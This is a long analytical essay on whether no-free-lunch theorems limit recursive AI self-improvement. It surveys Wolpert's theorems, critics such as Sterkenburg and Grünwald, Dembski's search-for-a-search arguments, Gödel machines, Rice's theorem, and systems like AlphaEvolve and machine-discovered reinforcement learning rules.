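Chollet claims that human intelligence is specialised in being human. Yudkowsky replies that some problems are much broader than others. People can work on the Moon, although they didn't evolve to, because it has enough in common with the Earth. An electron has the same charge there as here, so learning from past experience still works. Human intelligence would fail in a universe where the next measured charge had no relation to earlier ones. Chollet is right that intelligence depends on its surroundings, but human intelligence may work in most of our universe.

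This defeats the argument from the theorem, but it doesn't show how far beyond human ability a machine could go, because nobody can build the most general predictor on Yudkowsky's list.

*No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, a page on the website Arbital, also argues against the sceptics that a theorem ruling out effective machine intelligence would rule out effective human intelligence, because the human brain is a physical system too. Since people do solve problems, no true theorem can rule out a machine that does at least as well. Chollet could accept this, because he never claimed that human intelligence fails at its own problems. The sceptic would then have to explain why machines should stop near the human level, since nothing in the theorem refers to that level.

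Arbital also mentions the second law of thermodynamics, a theorem-like limit that does apply in practice and rules out perpetual-motion machines in our universe. Bartlett compared a universal search method to such a machine, and a method that beat all others on every possible problem would indeed be impossible. But engineers give up on perpetual motion because the second law applies to any machine they could build, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems rely on an equal weighting of problems that doesn't hold for the ones AI researchers face.

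### A version of the argument from evolution

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to keep the sceptical conclusion without weighting all problems equally. In a July 2017 essay, now on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, he concedes that the theorems don't account for how likely each problem is. He proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle", that adapting a system to one task usually makes it worse at others.

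Hoel argues that no organism could be fitter in every environment than anything now living there, although we can define one. It would have to resist heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive hardship better than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. A mutation that helps in one environment often, and perhaps always, hurts in another, which would explain why evolution keeps producing new forms and never arrives at a final one. He thinks the same of minds, and expects many kinds of specialised intelligence instead of a single superintelligence. He also cites research by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a whole range of computer games.

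In a later note, Hoel concedes that single AI agents can now do well at several tasks, and that he expects human-level general AI in his lifetime. He still considers true superintelligence impossible.

One reader replied that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, regardless of the theorems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and people may be a long way from that limit. The reader compared the no-free-lunch argument to saying that no machine can be faster than a person because the speed of light limits all speeds. They also pointed out that software can reorganise itself for a task much more easily than a body can.

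Hoel's principle is a plausible reason to doubt that one system could be best at everything, but recursive self-improvement only needs a system that is better than people at AI research. If specialists do beat generalists, as Hoel believes, a machine specialised in AI research should be especially good at it.

### Which assumption, and who has to justify it?

Wolpert gives the strongest reply to these objections in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He argues that his results don't depend on believing that all problems have equal weight, because methods also tie when averaged over all possible weightings. Loosely speaking, as many weightings favour one method as favour the other. So critics who say that the real weights are unequal also have to say how they are unequal and why their chosen method suits those weights.

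His central example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one that makes the most errors, and by the learning theorem it works as well on average as cross-validation.

In the 2021 paper, Wolpert considers two learners, one that predicts the more common label in its data and one that predicts the less common label. If the pictures are all cats or all trucks, cross-validation picks the first learner, which is always right, and anti-cross-validation picks the second, which is always wrong. Since the two learners always disagree, whenever one method's choice does better than a coin toss, the other's does worse. The theorem guarantees that some weighting of the problems favours anti-cross-validation.

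It is easy to find one with three pictures. Suppose the only possible labellings are "cat, cat, truck" and "truck, truck, cat". A researcher who sees the first two labels finds that "more of the same" correctly predicts the second from the first, so she picks the first learner. That learner then mislabels the third picture, which the absurd method labels correctly.

Most people would say that the world isn't like that. Wolpert agrees that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, but he argues that this confidence rests on an assumption about the world that is very difficult to express mathematically and that nobody has formalised. He raises the same objection to appeals to description length, because proving that some methods are better under the universal prior requires assuming that prior in the first place.

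The laboratory depends on this assumption too. When a new training algorithm does well on some test pictures, the laboratory keeps it and expects it to do well on others. A machine that took over the work would need the same assumption.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), Sterkenburg and Grünwald dispute how much follows from Wolpert's reply. They argue that averaging over all weightings raises the same problem again, because the average treats every weighting as equally important and one can ask why it should. Wolpert's own proof supports this criticism. When he averages over all the weightings, every function ends up with the same probability, so the more general theorem reduces to the original equal-weight average. With two functions, for instance, a 70–30 weighting and a 30–70 weighting average to 50–50.

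Sterkenburg and Grünwald also consider equal weights a bad starting point. They quote Rao and colleagues, who wrote earlier that such weights describe "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". If no algorithm can learn, it is not very informative that they all do equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think other critics conceded too much by trying to prove that the real weights are different. They say Wolpert has to justify the weights behind his claim if he wants to claim that all learning algorithms are equivalent.

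Wolpert takes a more modest position in his later papers. He calls the equal weights a mathematical tool and says the theorems do not assume the universe works that way. On this reading, the theorems show that no method can be justified without assumptions, but some methods may still be much better than others in the real world.

A weaker theorem holds without any weights. For every rule that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well, so there is no universal learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule is wrong on all three days in exactly one history, and some other rule gets that history entirely right.

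That is still far from the sceptics' conclusion. The same authors report a result by Gordon Belot about predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s. By some standards of success, every computable predictor has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in other cases too, so none is best. The result shows that the rival exists but gives no method for finding it quickly. Step 4 of the sceptics' argument treats "no best method" as if it meant "no room for improvement", and Belot's result shows that these are different claims.

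Sterkenburg and Grünwald justify learning methods relative to a model, by which they mean a set of hypotheses worth considering. Many standard methods need a model as well as data, and the user chooses the model for the problem at hand. Learning theory can then prove that picking the hypothesis with the fewest errors is a better way to use that model than picking the one with the most. A team working on the training algorithm might assume that similar step sizes give similar results. It has to defend that assumption for its own problem, but it doesn't have to prove that the universe is orderly in general.

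This account may also limit what the theorems imply about people. The theorems cover rules that give a definite conclusion for every set of data, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest that everyday and scientific reasoning may be too informal to count as such a rule. Holloway could use this to defend his exemption for human insight. But it would not show that the informal part of human reasoning is better than a rule, and an AI system that reads papers and code before proposing an experiment also uses more than test results.

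Goldblum and colleagues answer the factual question with the kind of statement Wolpert asks for. They argue that the learning problems we care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are biased towards that kind of structure. They say that objects with very long descriptions are extremely uncommon in practice, although such objects make up nearly all the possibilities.

Ordinary file compression supports them on the second point. A compression program that allows perfect recovery can shorten at most one in 2⁹⁹⁹ files of any given length by 1,000 bits or more. Yet such programs routinely save far more than 1,000 bits on text and uncompressed photographs, which would essentially never happen if all files were equally likely.

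Wolpert could still answer that the compressibility of past data proves nothing about future data, and logically he would be right. But the sceptics cannot use this answer to predict a slow takeoff, because someone who rejects every inference from past cases to future ones has no basis for predicting any takeoff speed. The sceptics also make such an inference themselves, since they expect self-improving systems to stall partly because AM and Eurisko did.

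### Free lunches in self-play

Self-play is one kind of search in which some methods are better than others even when every possible problem has equal weight. In self-play, players compete in training games to produce a champion that will later face an opponent. Wolpert and Macready analysed this case in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), judging the champion by the worst result any opponent could inflict on it.

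In their smallest example, the champion has two strategies and the opponent has two replies to each. This makes four possible games, each with a good or bad result for the champion, and so 16 possible tables of results. A strategy is safe if it gets a good result against both replies. Suppose there is time for two training games before choosing a strategy.

One method plays both replies against the first strategy, keeps that strategy if it is safe and otherwise switches to the second. It ends with a safe strategy in seven of the 16 tables, because the first strategy is safe in four and the second is safe in three of the remaining 12. Another method plays one reply against each strategy and picks a strategy that got a good result. It ends with a safe strategy in only six tables. Choosing without any training games succeeds in four.

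The search theorem covers only measures of success that depend solely on the scores the searcher has seen. Here success also depends on a reply that the searcher may never have tested, so the theorem doesn't require the two methods to tie, even though each plays two different games. The first method does better because it learns everything it needs to know about one strategy, while the second is left with an untested reply whichever strategy it chooses.

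The advantage is modest in larger cases too. One such case has ten strategies, ten replies to each and ten training games, with results spread evenly between 0 and 1. Wolpert and Macready's formulas give an average guaranteed result of about 0.123 for the first method, 0.100 for the second and 0.091 for a champion chosen without training games.

A bad result against one reply can also make it unnecessary to test a strategy against the others. If one strategy guarantees a result of at least 0.4 and another has already scored 0.2 against one reply, the second strategy's guarantee is lower whatever happens in its remaining games. A method that skips those games is better on average than one that plays them. Similarly, a laboratory that wants a model to withstand every known attack can reject a candidate after one successful attack, without testing the rest.

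In biological coevolution, where species adapt to one another, there is usually no champion and no later contest to prepare for. Wolpert and Macready found that in this case all search methods again perform equally well on average over all possible problems, as long as they never revisit the same combination of strategies.

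## Can a system search for a better way to search?

A searcher with no advantage over its rivals could still outperform them by finding a better search method and switching to it. In the laboratory example, the model would look for better ways of choosing which changes to test, as well as better changes. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this case, where a system improves its own ability to improve. But looking for a search method is itself a search, so a sceptic can apply the no-free-lunch argument to it too. Researchers have proved no-free-lunch theorems for searches over methods, and most of these assume, like the original, that every possibility counts equally.

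### What a better search costs

Dembski (2006) asked in *The Conservation of Information* whether a "search for a search" is any easier than the original search. Dembski and Marks (2010) answered in *The Search for a Search* that it is at least as hard. They compare every search with a single blind pick. If the blind pick hits the target with probability $p$ and the search hits it with probability $q$, the search has $\log_2(q/p)$ bits of what they call active information. One bit means that the search is twice as likely to succeed as the blind pick.

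Their simplest example is a grid of 16 squares with the target in the bottom right corner, so a blind pick succeeds one time in 16. The searcher has two other methods: picking at random from the right-hand column of four squares, or from the bottom three rows, which contain 12. If the searcher tosses a coin to choose between them, the chance of success is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

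which is a gain of about 1.4 bits. But both methods happen to favour that corner. If the target is in the bottom left corner instead, the right-hand column never contains it, and the chance drops to 1/24, which is worse than a blind pick. Dembski and Marks prove that the average over every possible method, with equal weight, is exactly the chance of a blind pick. Any gain therefore needs some reason for preferring certain methods, and the same goes for methods of choosing methods, however many levels there are.

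They also report that a method chosen without information does worse on average than a blind pick, but this result comes from measuring success in bits. Suppose there are two candidates, and a method picks one of them 75% of the time. It gains 0.58 bits if that candidate is the target and loses 1 bit if it isn't, for an average loss of 0.21 bits. Its average chance of success is still one half, the same as for a blind pick.

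Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, put the cost of a good match between method and problem in a simple form. Take any search method and all the problems on which a blind pick succeeds with probability $p$. The share of those problems on which the method succeeds with probability $q$ or more, per test, is at most

$$\frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose there are a million possible changes to the training algorithm and only one is an improvement, so $p$ is one in a million. The laboratory wants a method with at least a 10% chance of picking it, so $q$ is 0.1. Whatever evidence the method has, its chances of picking each change add up to 1, so at most ten changes can have a chance of 10% or more. The method therefore reaches the 10% target for at most ten of the million changes that could be the improvement, which is one in 100,000, or $p/q$.

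The gain is $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 16.6 bits. If the million changes are sorted into 100,000 groups of ten, telling the searcher which group contains the improvement takes 16.6 bits, and a random pick from that group succeeds one time in ten. This is little more than two characters of text take up in a computer file, but the sender has to know which group is the right one.

Montañez proved the same bound for choosing a method when the problem is fixed. Here a method is a list of a million chances that add up to 1, and all such lists have equal weight. The actual share can be far smaller than the bound. With a single improvement among a million changes, the share of lists that give it a chance of 10% or more is $0.9^{999{,}999}$, or about one in $10^{45{,}757}$. Finding such a list blindly would take about 152,000 bits, and finding one that gives a 20% chance would take roughly twice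 as many. This is the exponential growth that Dembski and Marks prove in what they call the vertical no-free-lunch theorem. The number of bits is so high because a list drawn at random spreads its chances thinly over nearly all the candidates. But nobody designs a search method by drawing a million numbers at random, and the same improvement can take 16.6 bits or 152,000 depending on how one counts possible methods.

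Dembski and Marks justify equal weights with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, under which someone who knows nothing about a set of possibilities should treat them as equally likely. The principle doesn't apply to a laboratory that has already tested thousands of changes, unless the results carry no information about the next change.

Montañez claims that his bound avoids the usual objection to equal weights, because the share of favourable problems is small whichever problems are common in the real world. The share is small, but it doesn't determine how often favourable problems come up. If the improvement is nearly always in one of the ten places that a method favours, the method nearly always does well. Montañez also says that a net gain requires the real distribution of problems to favour the method, which is what critics said about the original theorem.

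He also gives a formula for what evidence can contribute:

$$q \le \frac{I(T;F) + D + 1}{-\log_2 p}$$

Here $I(T;F)$ is the number of bits that the evidence $F$, such as test results or training data, carries about the target $T$. $D$ measures how predictable the target was beforehand and is zero if all targets were equally likely. The 1 allows for luck. With $p$ at one in a million, the denominator is about 20. Even if the evidence carries no information about an unpredictable target, the formula allows a success rate of up to 5%, which is generous. At 19 bits, the limit reaches 100% and no longer restricts the searcher.

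Montañez's set of problems pairs every target with every possible body of evidence, including useless or misleading evidence. In the laboratory, an improvement is by definition a change that raises the number of correct labels, so the tests do provide information about the target. But testing one change provides no information about other changes unless similar changes have similar effects. Montañez makes this point about tuning settings such as the step size, and he expects better tuning methods to come from exploiting such similarities.

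### Evolution and the missing information

Dembski belonged to the Discovery Institute's Center for Science and Culture, which promotes intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. In *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (2009), he announced an earlier paper he wrote with Marks as support for that view. The argument is that evolution is a search that does far better than blind picking, so somebody must have supplied the information behind its success.

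This origin is no reason to reject the theorems, which are correct statements about averages. Biologists who oppose intelligent design accept them too. *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, states that the dispute is only over what follows from the theorems.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorems and Their Applications to Evolutionary Algorithms*, Perakh (2003) replied to Dembski that the theorems average over all possible fitness landscapes, where a landscape assigns a fitness to every possible organism. They therefore place no limit on how well evolution does on a particular landscape. Another early reply to Dembski was that evolution is not a search because it has no target. Perakh thought this reply needed correcting, because the theorems compare lists of scores and apply whether or not a search has a target.

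Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, built a simple model to show how much a landscape can contribute. An imaginary organism has a stretch of DNA with 1,000 bases, each one of four kinds. Changing a single base can produce 3,000 neighbouring sequences. At each step the organism moves to the fittest neighbour if it is fitter than the current sequence. Felsenstein and English point out that after one step the organism is about 3,001 times as likely as a single blind pick to have found the fittest possible sequence.

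That comparison overstates the organism's advantage, because the organism has examined 3,001 sequences, and blind search would have the same chance if it tested as many. English also simulated a landscape where each sequence has a random fitness unrelated to its neighbours'. The organism typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences. Blind search reaches that level with about 5,000 tests, and the organism examines 3,000 neighbours at every step. Climbing therefore has no advantage on such a landscape, as we would expect from the original theorem.

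The real advantage comes from smooth fitness landscapes. Felsenstein and English argue that ordinary physics produces them because distant parts interact weakly, so one small change rarely has the same effect as changing everything. In the extreme case, each base contributes to fitness separately. The organism then corrects one base per step and reaches the fittest sequence within 1,000 steps, or about three million tests, although there are some $10^{602}$ possible sequences.

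Picking out one sequence from that many takes 2,000 bits. The organism gets them two at a time, since each step settles which of four bases belongs in one position. The bits come from the tests, not from an answer supplied in advance, and the tests can provide them because the bases contribute separately. Felsenstein and English leave it to cosmologists to explain why physics allows this.

The laboratory can get its 16.6 bits in the same way. Seventeen tests reduce a million possible changes to at most eight if each test rules out half of those remaining, but leave 999,983 if each rules out only the change it tries.

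### Methods that choose methods

Some programs, called hyper-heuristics, already search among search methods. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for searching. Choosing among methods differs from choosing among ordinary candidates because the results of different methods can be related even when the candidates' scores are not.

The three candidates A, B and C, each scoring 0 or 1, are enough to show this. One method tests A and then B, another tests A and then C, and the adaptive rule tests A, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Across the eight possible objective functions, the adaptive rule finds a 1 exactly when A-then-C does, which is on six of them. Trying A-then-C after the adaptive rule fails therefore never finds a 1, whereas trying A-then-B raises the total to seven.

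If we count the number of methods tried, one way of choosing methods therefore beats another, even with equal weight on every function. But the better chooser sometimes tests all three candidates, while the other never tests more than two. If we instead count the number of different candidates tested, the original theorem still holds, because a procedure that picks a method and then runs it is itself a search method. Adding more levels doesn't change this, so with equal weights a self-improving system gains nothing at any level. If the problems have some regularity, however, the system can use it at every level.

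Choosing a method by its record works only if past performance predicts future performance. Wolpert showed this with anti-cross-validation, the rule of picking the worst performer. A laboratory that compares two ways of proposing changes on last year's models and adopts the winner assumes that the winner will also do better on next year's. Wolpert adds that any rule for choosing methods has an opposite, and that on some weightings of the problems the opposite beats random guessing while the rule itself does not.

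The assumption has often held in practice. Wolpert reports that stacking, a technique he introduced for combining learning methods according to their performance, beat 203 alternatives at predicting missing links in networks. He also reports that search programs find the best solution faster when they use cross-validation to adjust their settings as they run.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to defend this kind of choice without assuming anything about the world. His proposal, meta-induction, is to track several predictors and rely more on those with better records. One well-known rule of this type picks a predictor at random each round, favoring those that have made fewer mistakes. With ten predictors and 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, the rule makes at most about 34 more mistakes, on average, than the best of the ten. This holds for any sequence of outcomes fixed in advance, without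 assuming how likely each sequence is.

The guarantee only limits how much worse the rule can do than the best available predictor. If the best of the ten makes 100 mistakes, the rule makes no more than about 134 on average. If the best makes 480, the rule may make 514, which is worse than tossing a coin. Averaged over all possible sequences, the rule is wrong half the time, as the learning theorem requires, but it can do much better than a fixed choice of predictor on some sequences and only slightly worse on the rest.

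Wolpert accepts guarantees of this kind and calls them free lunches, but he rejects Schurz's claim that they solve Hume's problem. Under conventional decision theory, a person should compare methods by their expected results, so a lopsided pattern of wins and losses is no reason to prefer one. Wolpert also thinks the guarantees are weak for real science, where researchers consider only a few theories at a time and rarely switch between them.

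With meta-induction, a self-improving system could adopt a new method without falling far behind its old one, as long as it keeps the old method in the pool and tracks the results of both. But meta-induction can't produce a good method that isn't already in the pool.

For machines that predict endless sequences of 0s and 1s, there is always a better method to find. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, quotes a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam for building one. For any such machine, we can write down a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the machine predicts, so it gets every digit wrong. We can then build a second machine that predicts this sequence for as long as the digits match it and copies the first machine once they don't. The second machine learns everything the first one could learn, plus this sequence. The same construction can then improve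 the second machine, and so on forever.

In this narrow sense, a self-improving system would never run out of improvements. But each round adds only one sequence that nobody is likely to encounter, so the construction doesn't show how useful the improvements are.

Belot's other results limit every predictor without weighting the possibilities, so the objection to equal weights doesn't apply to them. For instance, if success means predicting every digit correctly from some point on, each method succeeds on only as many sequences as there are whole numbers, out of a far larger infinity of possible sequences. A self-improving system is subject to that limit too, but it matters only if the system has to predict sequences it can't learn.

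### A machine that proves its own improvements

A system could avoid judging methods by their record if it could prove that a new method was better before adopting it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical machine that does this. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine works as follows:

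1. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may be a poor one, and a program that searches for proofs.
2. It also contains a list of axioms. These describe its hardware, its own initial code, the cost of each operation, what its designers assume about the environment, and the goal, which is a formula for the value of what it achieves over its lifetime.
3. The proof searcher runs small programs that write proofs, and gives more time to the shorter ones. These programs can read the machine's code and propose a replacement for any part of it.
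4. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to the proposed replacement now has a higher expected value than keeping the present code and continuing to search.
5. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The replacement may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

The comparison in step 4 prevents the machine from accepting the first small improvement it finds. The value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better replacement later, so if waiting were worth more, the machine could not prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber therefore calls each switch globally optimal, meaning that it is better than waiting for whatever this proof searcher would find later, given these axioms and this goal. A much better program could exist that the searcher would never reach.

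Some of these proofs might be easy. If a change halves the running time of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating the exact value of making it or not making it. The proof would also cover the effect on later rewrites, because their value is part of the value of switching. So the machine needs no separate procedure for improving how it improves itself.

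Schmidhuber replies to the no-free-lunch objection that the theorems apply to the very special case of problems drawn independently, with equal probabilities, from a finite set. The Gödel machine's axioms can include different assumptions, for example that environments which take a long time to compute are unlikely. Its inductive bias is then explicit and open to inspection, but its designers still have to choose it. If the axioms made all environments equally likely, the machine could not prove that any way of choosing tests was better on average than any other. It could still prove that a faster version of its code was worth having, because the original theorem does not account for computing time.

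The main difficulty is the time needed to find the first proof. The initial searcher runs through proof-writing programs much as a blind search would. In a language with ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets $10^{-20}$ of the search time. If that program would write the proof in one second, the searcher needs around $10^{20}$ seconds, or about three trillion years. Schmidhuber shows that this factor does not grow as the proofs get harder, and the machine may remove much of it after its first rewrite, but it has to reach that rewrite first. He closes by asking which useful theorems the designers should add at the start so that the machine doesn't have to prove them itself.

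### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even with unlimited time, the machine would miss some improvements, because it ignores any change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The statement that a particular change is an improvement could be one of them.

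Under Rice's theorem, from 1953, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of behavior, such as eventually printing "cat", if some programs have that property and others lack it. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. For any program, we can write a new one that runs it silently and then prints "cat". The new program prints "cat" exactly when the original stops, so a perfect checker for printing "cat" could also be used to determine whether each program stops.

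This rules out a program that can judge every possible self-rewrite correctly. A program that sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible, and so is a proof that a particular rewrite is better. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions with a time limit. For example, the laboratory can find out whether a model labels a picture correctly within one second by running it for one second. Schmidhuber argues that the theorem's infinite range of cases hardly matters for a machine with a limited lifetime. He adds that people face the same limits, because they can't prove what is unprovable either.

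*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Majumdar applies Rice's theorem to this definition and concludes that no computable procedure can certify every system that has AGI and no others, even when a system runs the procedure on itself. Majumdar infers that self-improvement schemes that rely on certifying their own AGI are ill-posed.

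Most schemes don't need such a certificate. The model in the laboratory only needs evidence that its successor is better at certain work, which is a much narrower claim than that the successor has AGI. Its test also doesn't have to recognize every improvement, because a test that rejects every doubtful change can still accept a long series of good ones. Rice's theorem means that such a test will miss some improvements, but it gives no estimate of how many or how valuable they would be.

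### Testing instead of proving

Yampolskiy distinguishes two ways for software to find improvements to itself. It can search all possible programs for one it can prove is better, as the Gödel machine does in principle, or it can design a replacement and test it, as an engineer would. He considers the search for proofs infeasible in practice and cites Kristinn Thórisson and Eric Nivel, who argue that experiment is the only tractable way for a system to program itself. Later systems that rewrite their own code also use tests to judge their changes.

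Testing requires no proof because the laboratory observes what a program does instead of deriving it from the code. If a new training algorithm produces a model that labels more pictures correctly, nobody needs to know why. Such a test can detect improvements that no one could prove, but its results are uncertain in several ways.

A worthless change can pass a test by luck. Suppose models trained with the present algorithm label 90% of pictures correctly, and a change makes no difference. If the laboratory tests each version on its own 1,000 pictures, the changed version will still get at least 20 more right about 7% of the time. If that lead is enough to pass and only one change in 1,000 is an improvement, about 70 worthless changes will pass for each real improvement. If one change in 20 is an improvement, as with the good research team, the worthless changes that pass will only slightly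 outnumber the real improvements. With 10,000 pictures per version and the same required lead of two percentage points, fewer than one worthless change in 500,000 would pass.

Testing also depends on the same assumption as cross-validation. If the laboratory tests thousands of changes on the same pictures, it will tend to select changes that suit those pictures in particular.

Some effects of a change take too long to test. A change might raise this year's score but make the next ten improvements harder to find. Schmidhuber points out that a system whose goal covers its whole lifetime can't test two ways of behaving to the end, because the first test would use up the lifetime. In principle, a proof could show in advance whether a change would help.

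In earlier work, Schmidhuber and colleagues used a compromise called the success-story algorithm. A learning program changes its own rules and periodically checks how fast it has earned reward since each change. It undoes any change that wasn't followed by a lasting increase in that rate. The checks account for delayed effects that have already appeared, but a change that has passed every check may still turn out to be harmful.

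A proof's conclusion is only as reliable as its axioms. If the Gödel machine's designers are wrong about the environment, the machine can validly prove from its axioms that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber also notes that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic version would have to treat its theorems as true only with a certain probability.

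## How far does AI-guided search beat random search and methods designed by people?

How quickly a system can improve by testing depends on how many candidates it has to test before it finds a good one. Suppose each candidate has a chance $h$ of being good enough, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ trials find at least one good candidate is

$$1-(1-h)^n$$

If 5% of candidates are good enough, 59 random trials have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 20% are good enough, 14 trials give the same chance. The blind changes in the laboratory example had a hit rate of one in 1,000, so they would need 2,995 trials. When hits are rare, the number of trials needed is close to $3/h$, where $h$ is the hit rate, so doubling the hit rate roughly halves the work.

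A searcher can go from 5% to 20% by drawing candidates from a better pool, while still drawing them at random and keeping the good ones. So AI research could become several times faster even if the sceptics are right that it is optimised random search.

Better candidates may cost more, though. If each trial at the 20% hit rate costs six times as much as a trial at 5%, the 14 trials needed at 20% cost as much as 84 trials at 5%. The searcher with the 5% hit rate then spends less, because it needs only 59 trials.

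The hit rate also falls as a search succeeds, because each success raises the standard for the next. If candidates are independent draws from a fixed pool, draw $n+1$ has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being the best so far, since each of the $n+1$ draws is equally likely to be the best. Counting the first draw, a thousand draws produce about 7.5 records on average, and a million produce about 14.4. To do better, a searcher has to learn from its results and change the pool as it goes.

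### Random search as a yardstick

To measure how much a clever search method contributes, researchers have to compare it with random search on the same budget. In machine learning, they often do this for tuning, the choice of settings such as the step size. The usual reference for random search in tuning is a 2012 paper by James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio. Random search can beat a systematic search when only a few settings matter. Suppose a training algorithm has two settings but only one affects the result. A three-by-three grid takes nine trials to test three values of the setting that matters, while nine random trials test nine.

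Many researchers have left out the repeated runs that such comparisons need. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, checked recent papers on architecture search, which looks for good ways to connect the parts of a neural network. Nobody could exactly reproduce any of the methods, because none came with both published code and random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. For all but two of the methods, researchers reported only the best architecture they found, presumably from a single run, so readers can't tell whether the method was better or the run was lucky. Li and Talwalkar repeated their own version of random search with several sets of seeds.

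Random changes can produce working learning algorithms when a program also selects among them. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes the program Bartlett commented on, which evolves machine-learning algorithms. Starting from empty programs, it evolved neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's numbers to reduce its errors. The data in that test came from other neural networks, so a neural network was a natural solution. A second test reduced the bias towards known algorithms by using pictures from two classes and allowing more kinds of operation.

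They also started the program with an existing algorithm instead of an empty one, and it adapted the algorithm to the task. When a task required faster training, the program added a step size that shrinks over time. When memorising the examples was a risk, it added something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

Researchers already knew all these techniques, so the experiment shows only that blind variation and selection can repeat some human discoveries. People also chose the mathematical operations and the tasks. With a different set of operations, the same procedure might have found nothing useful in the same time.

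### Letting a language model propose the changes

A large language model has learned from a great deal of human writing and code, so it doesn't change a program blindly. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that pairs such a model with a program that checks and scores its proposals. The checks are there because language models often make plausible but incorrect statements. FunSearch surpassed the best-known results on some mathematical problems.

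Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, presented a more powerful successor. FunSearch looked for single functions, but AlphaEvolve can change entire codebases, according to Google DeepMind (2025), the Google laboratory that built both. AlphaEvolve works like this:

1. A person describes the problem in words and supplies a first program, usually a naive one, and an evaluator that scores programs.
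2. The system picks some of the better programs from its archive and puts them in a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes to the code. A fast model, Gemini Flash, covers a wide range of ideas, and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, contributes more thoughtful suggestions.
4. The system runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. The system adds the best correct programs to the archive and returns to step 2.

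In the laboratory example, the first program would be the current training algorithm, and the evaluator would train a model with each new version and count the labels that model gets right.

A system that kept only the highest-scoring programs could soon fill its archive with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve avoids this. It can evolve several populations separately, on "islands", and can keep good programs of different lengths or complexity even when another program scores higher.

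According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule tasks in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up an important routine in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These are Google's own figures, measured against how its systems ran before.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the saving in training time is a small case of recursive self-improvement. It is also an example of Chollet's bottlenecks. If 23% faster means the routine does 23% more work per second, it took up about 5% of the training time before the change. Even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only about 5%.

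AlphaEvolve's mathematical results often beat the previous best by only a small margin too. It improved the best-known bound for a problem called the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. A small improvement can still be a real discovery, but it is a poor measure of how much better one search method is than another.

### A learning rule that a machine discovered

A clearer win over human design comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers normally write the learning rule, which determines how the agent changes in response to experience. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used a machine to search for the rule instead.

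The rule, called Disco57, outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. It scored 13.86, averaged over the middle half of the results, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper. It also worked on benchmarks not used in the search, including Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack. Another rule, Disco103, was found using a more diverse set of environments and did even better.

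The discovered rule makes agents predict features of the near future that its designers had not specified. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions capture upcoming events such as large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's behaviour is.

The no-free-lunch theorems allow for a rule like this, because the games share regularities that it can use. The result counts against Bartlett's expectation that machine search would not carry over to larger and broader problems. The rule helped agents learn Crafter and NetHack, which are different from the Atari games, without a new search. People still chose the games and the kind of rule to look for, so the machine took over only the step of finding the rule.

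### The same budget for simpler methods

AlphaEvolve's results show that its loop works, but not that the loop needs an archive, islands or selection by score. Testing that requires giving the same language model and budget to a simpler method. The simplest method uses the model to write many programs, each from scratch, and keeps the best. Researchers often call this random sampling. It ignores earlier results, but it isn't blind random search, because each program still draws on what the model learned in training.

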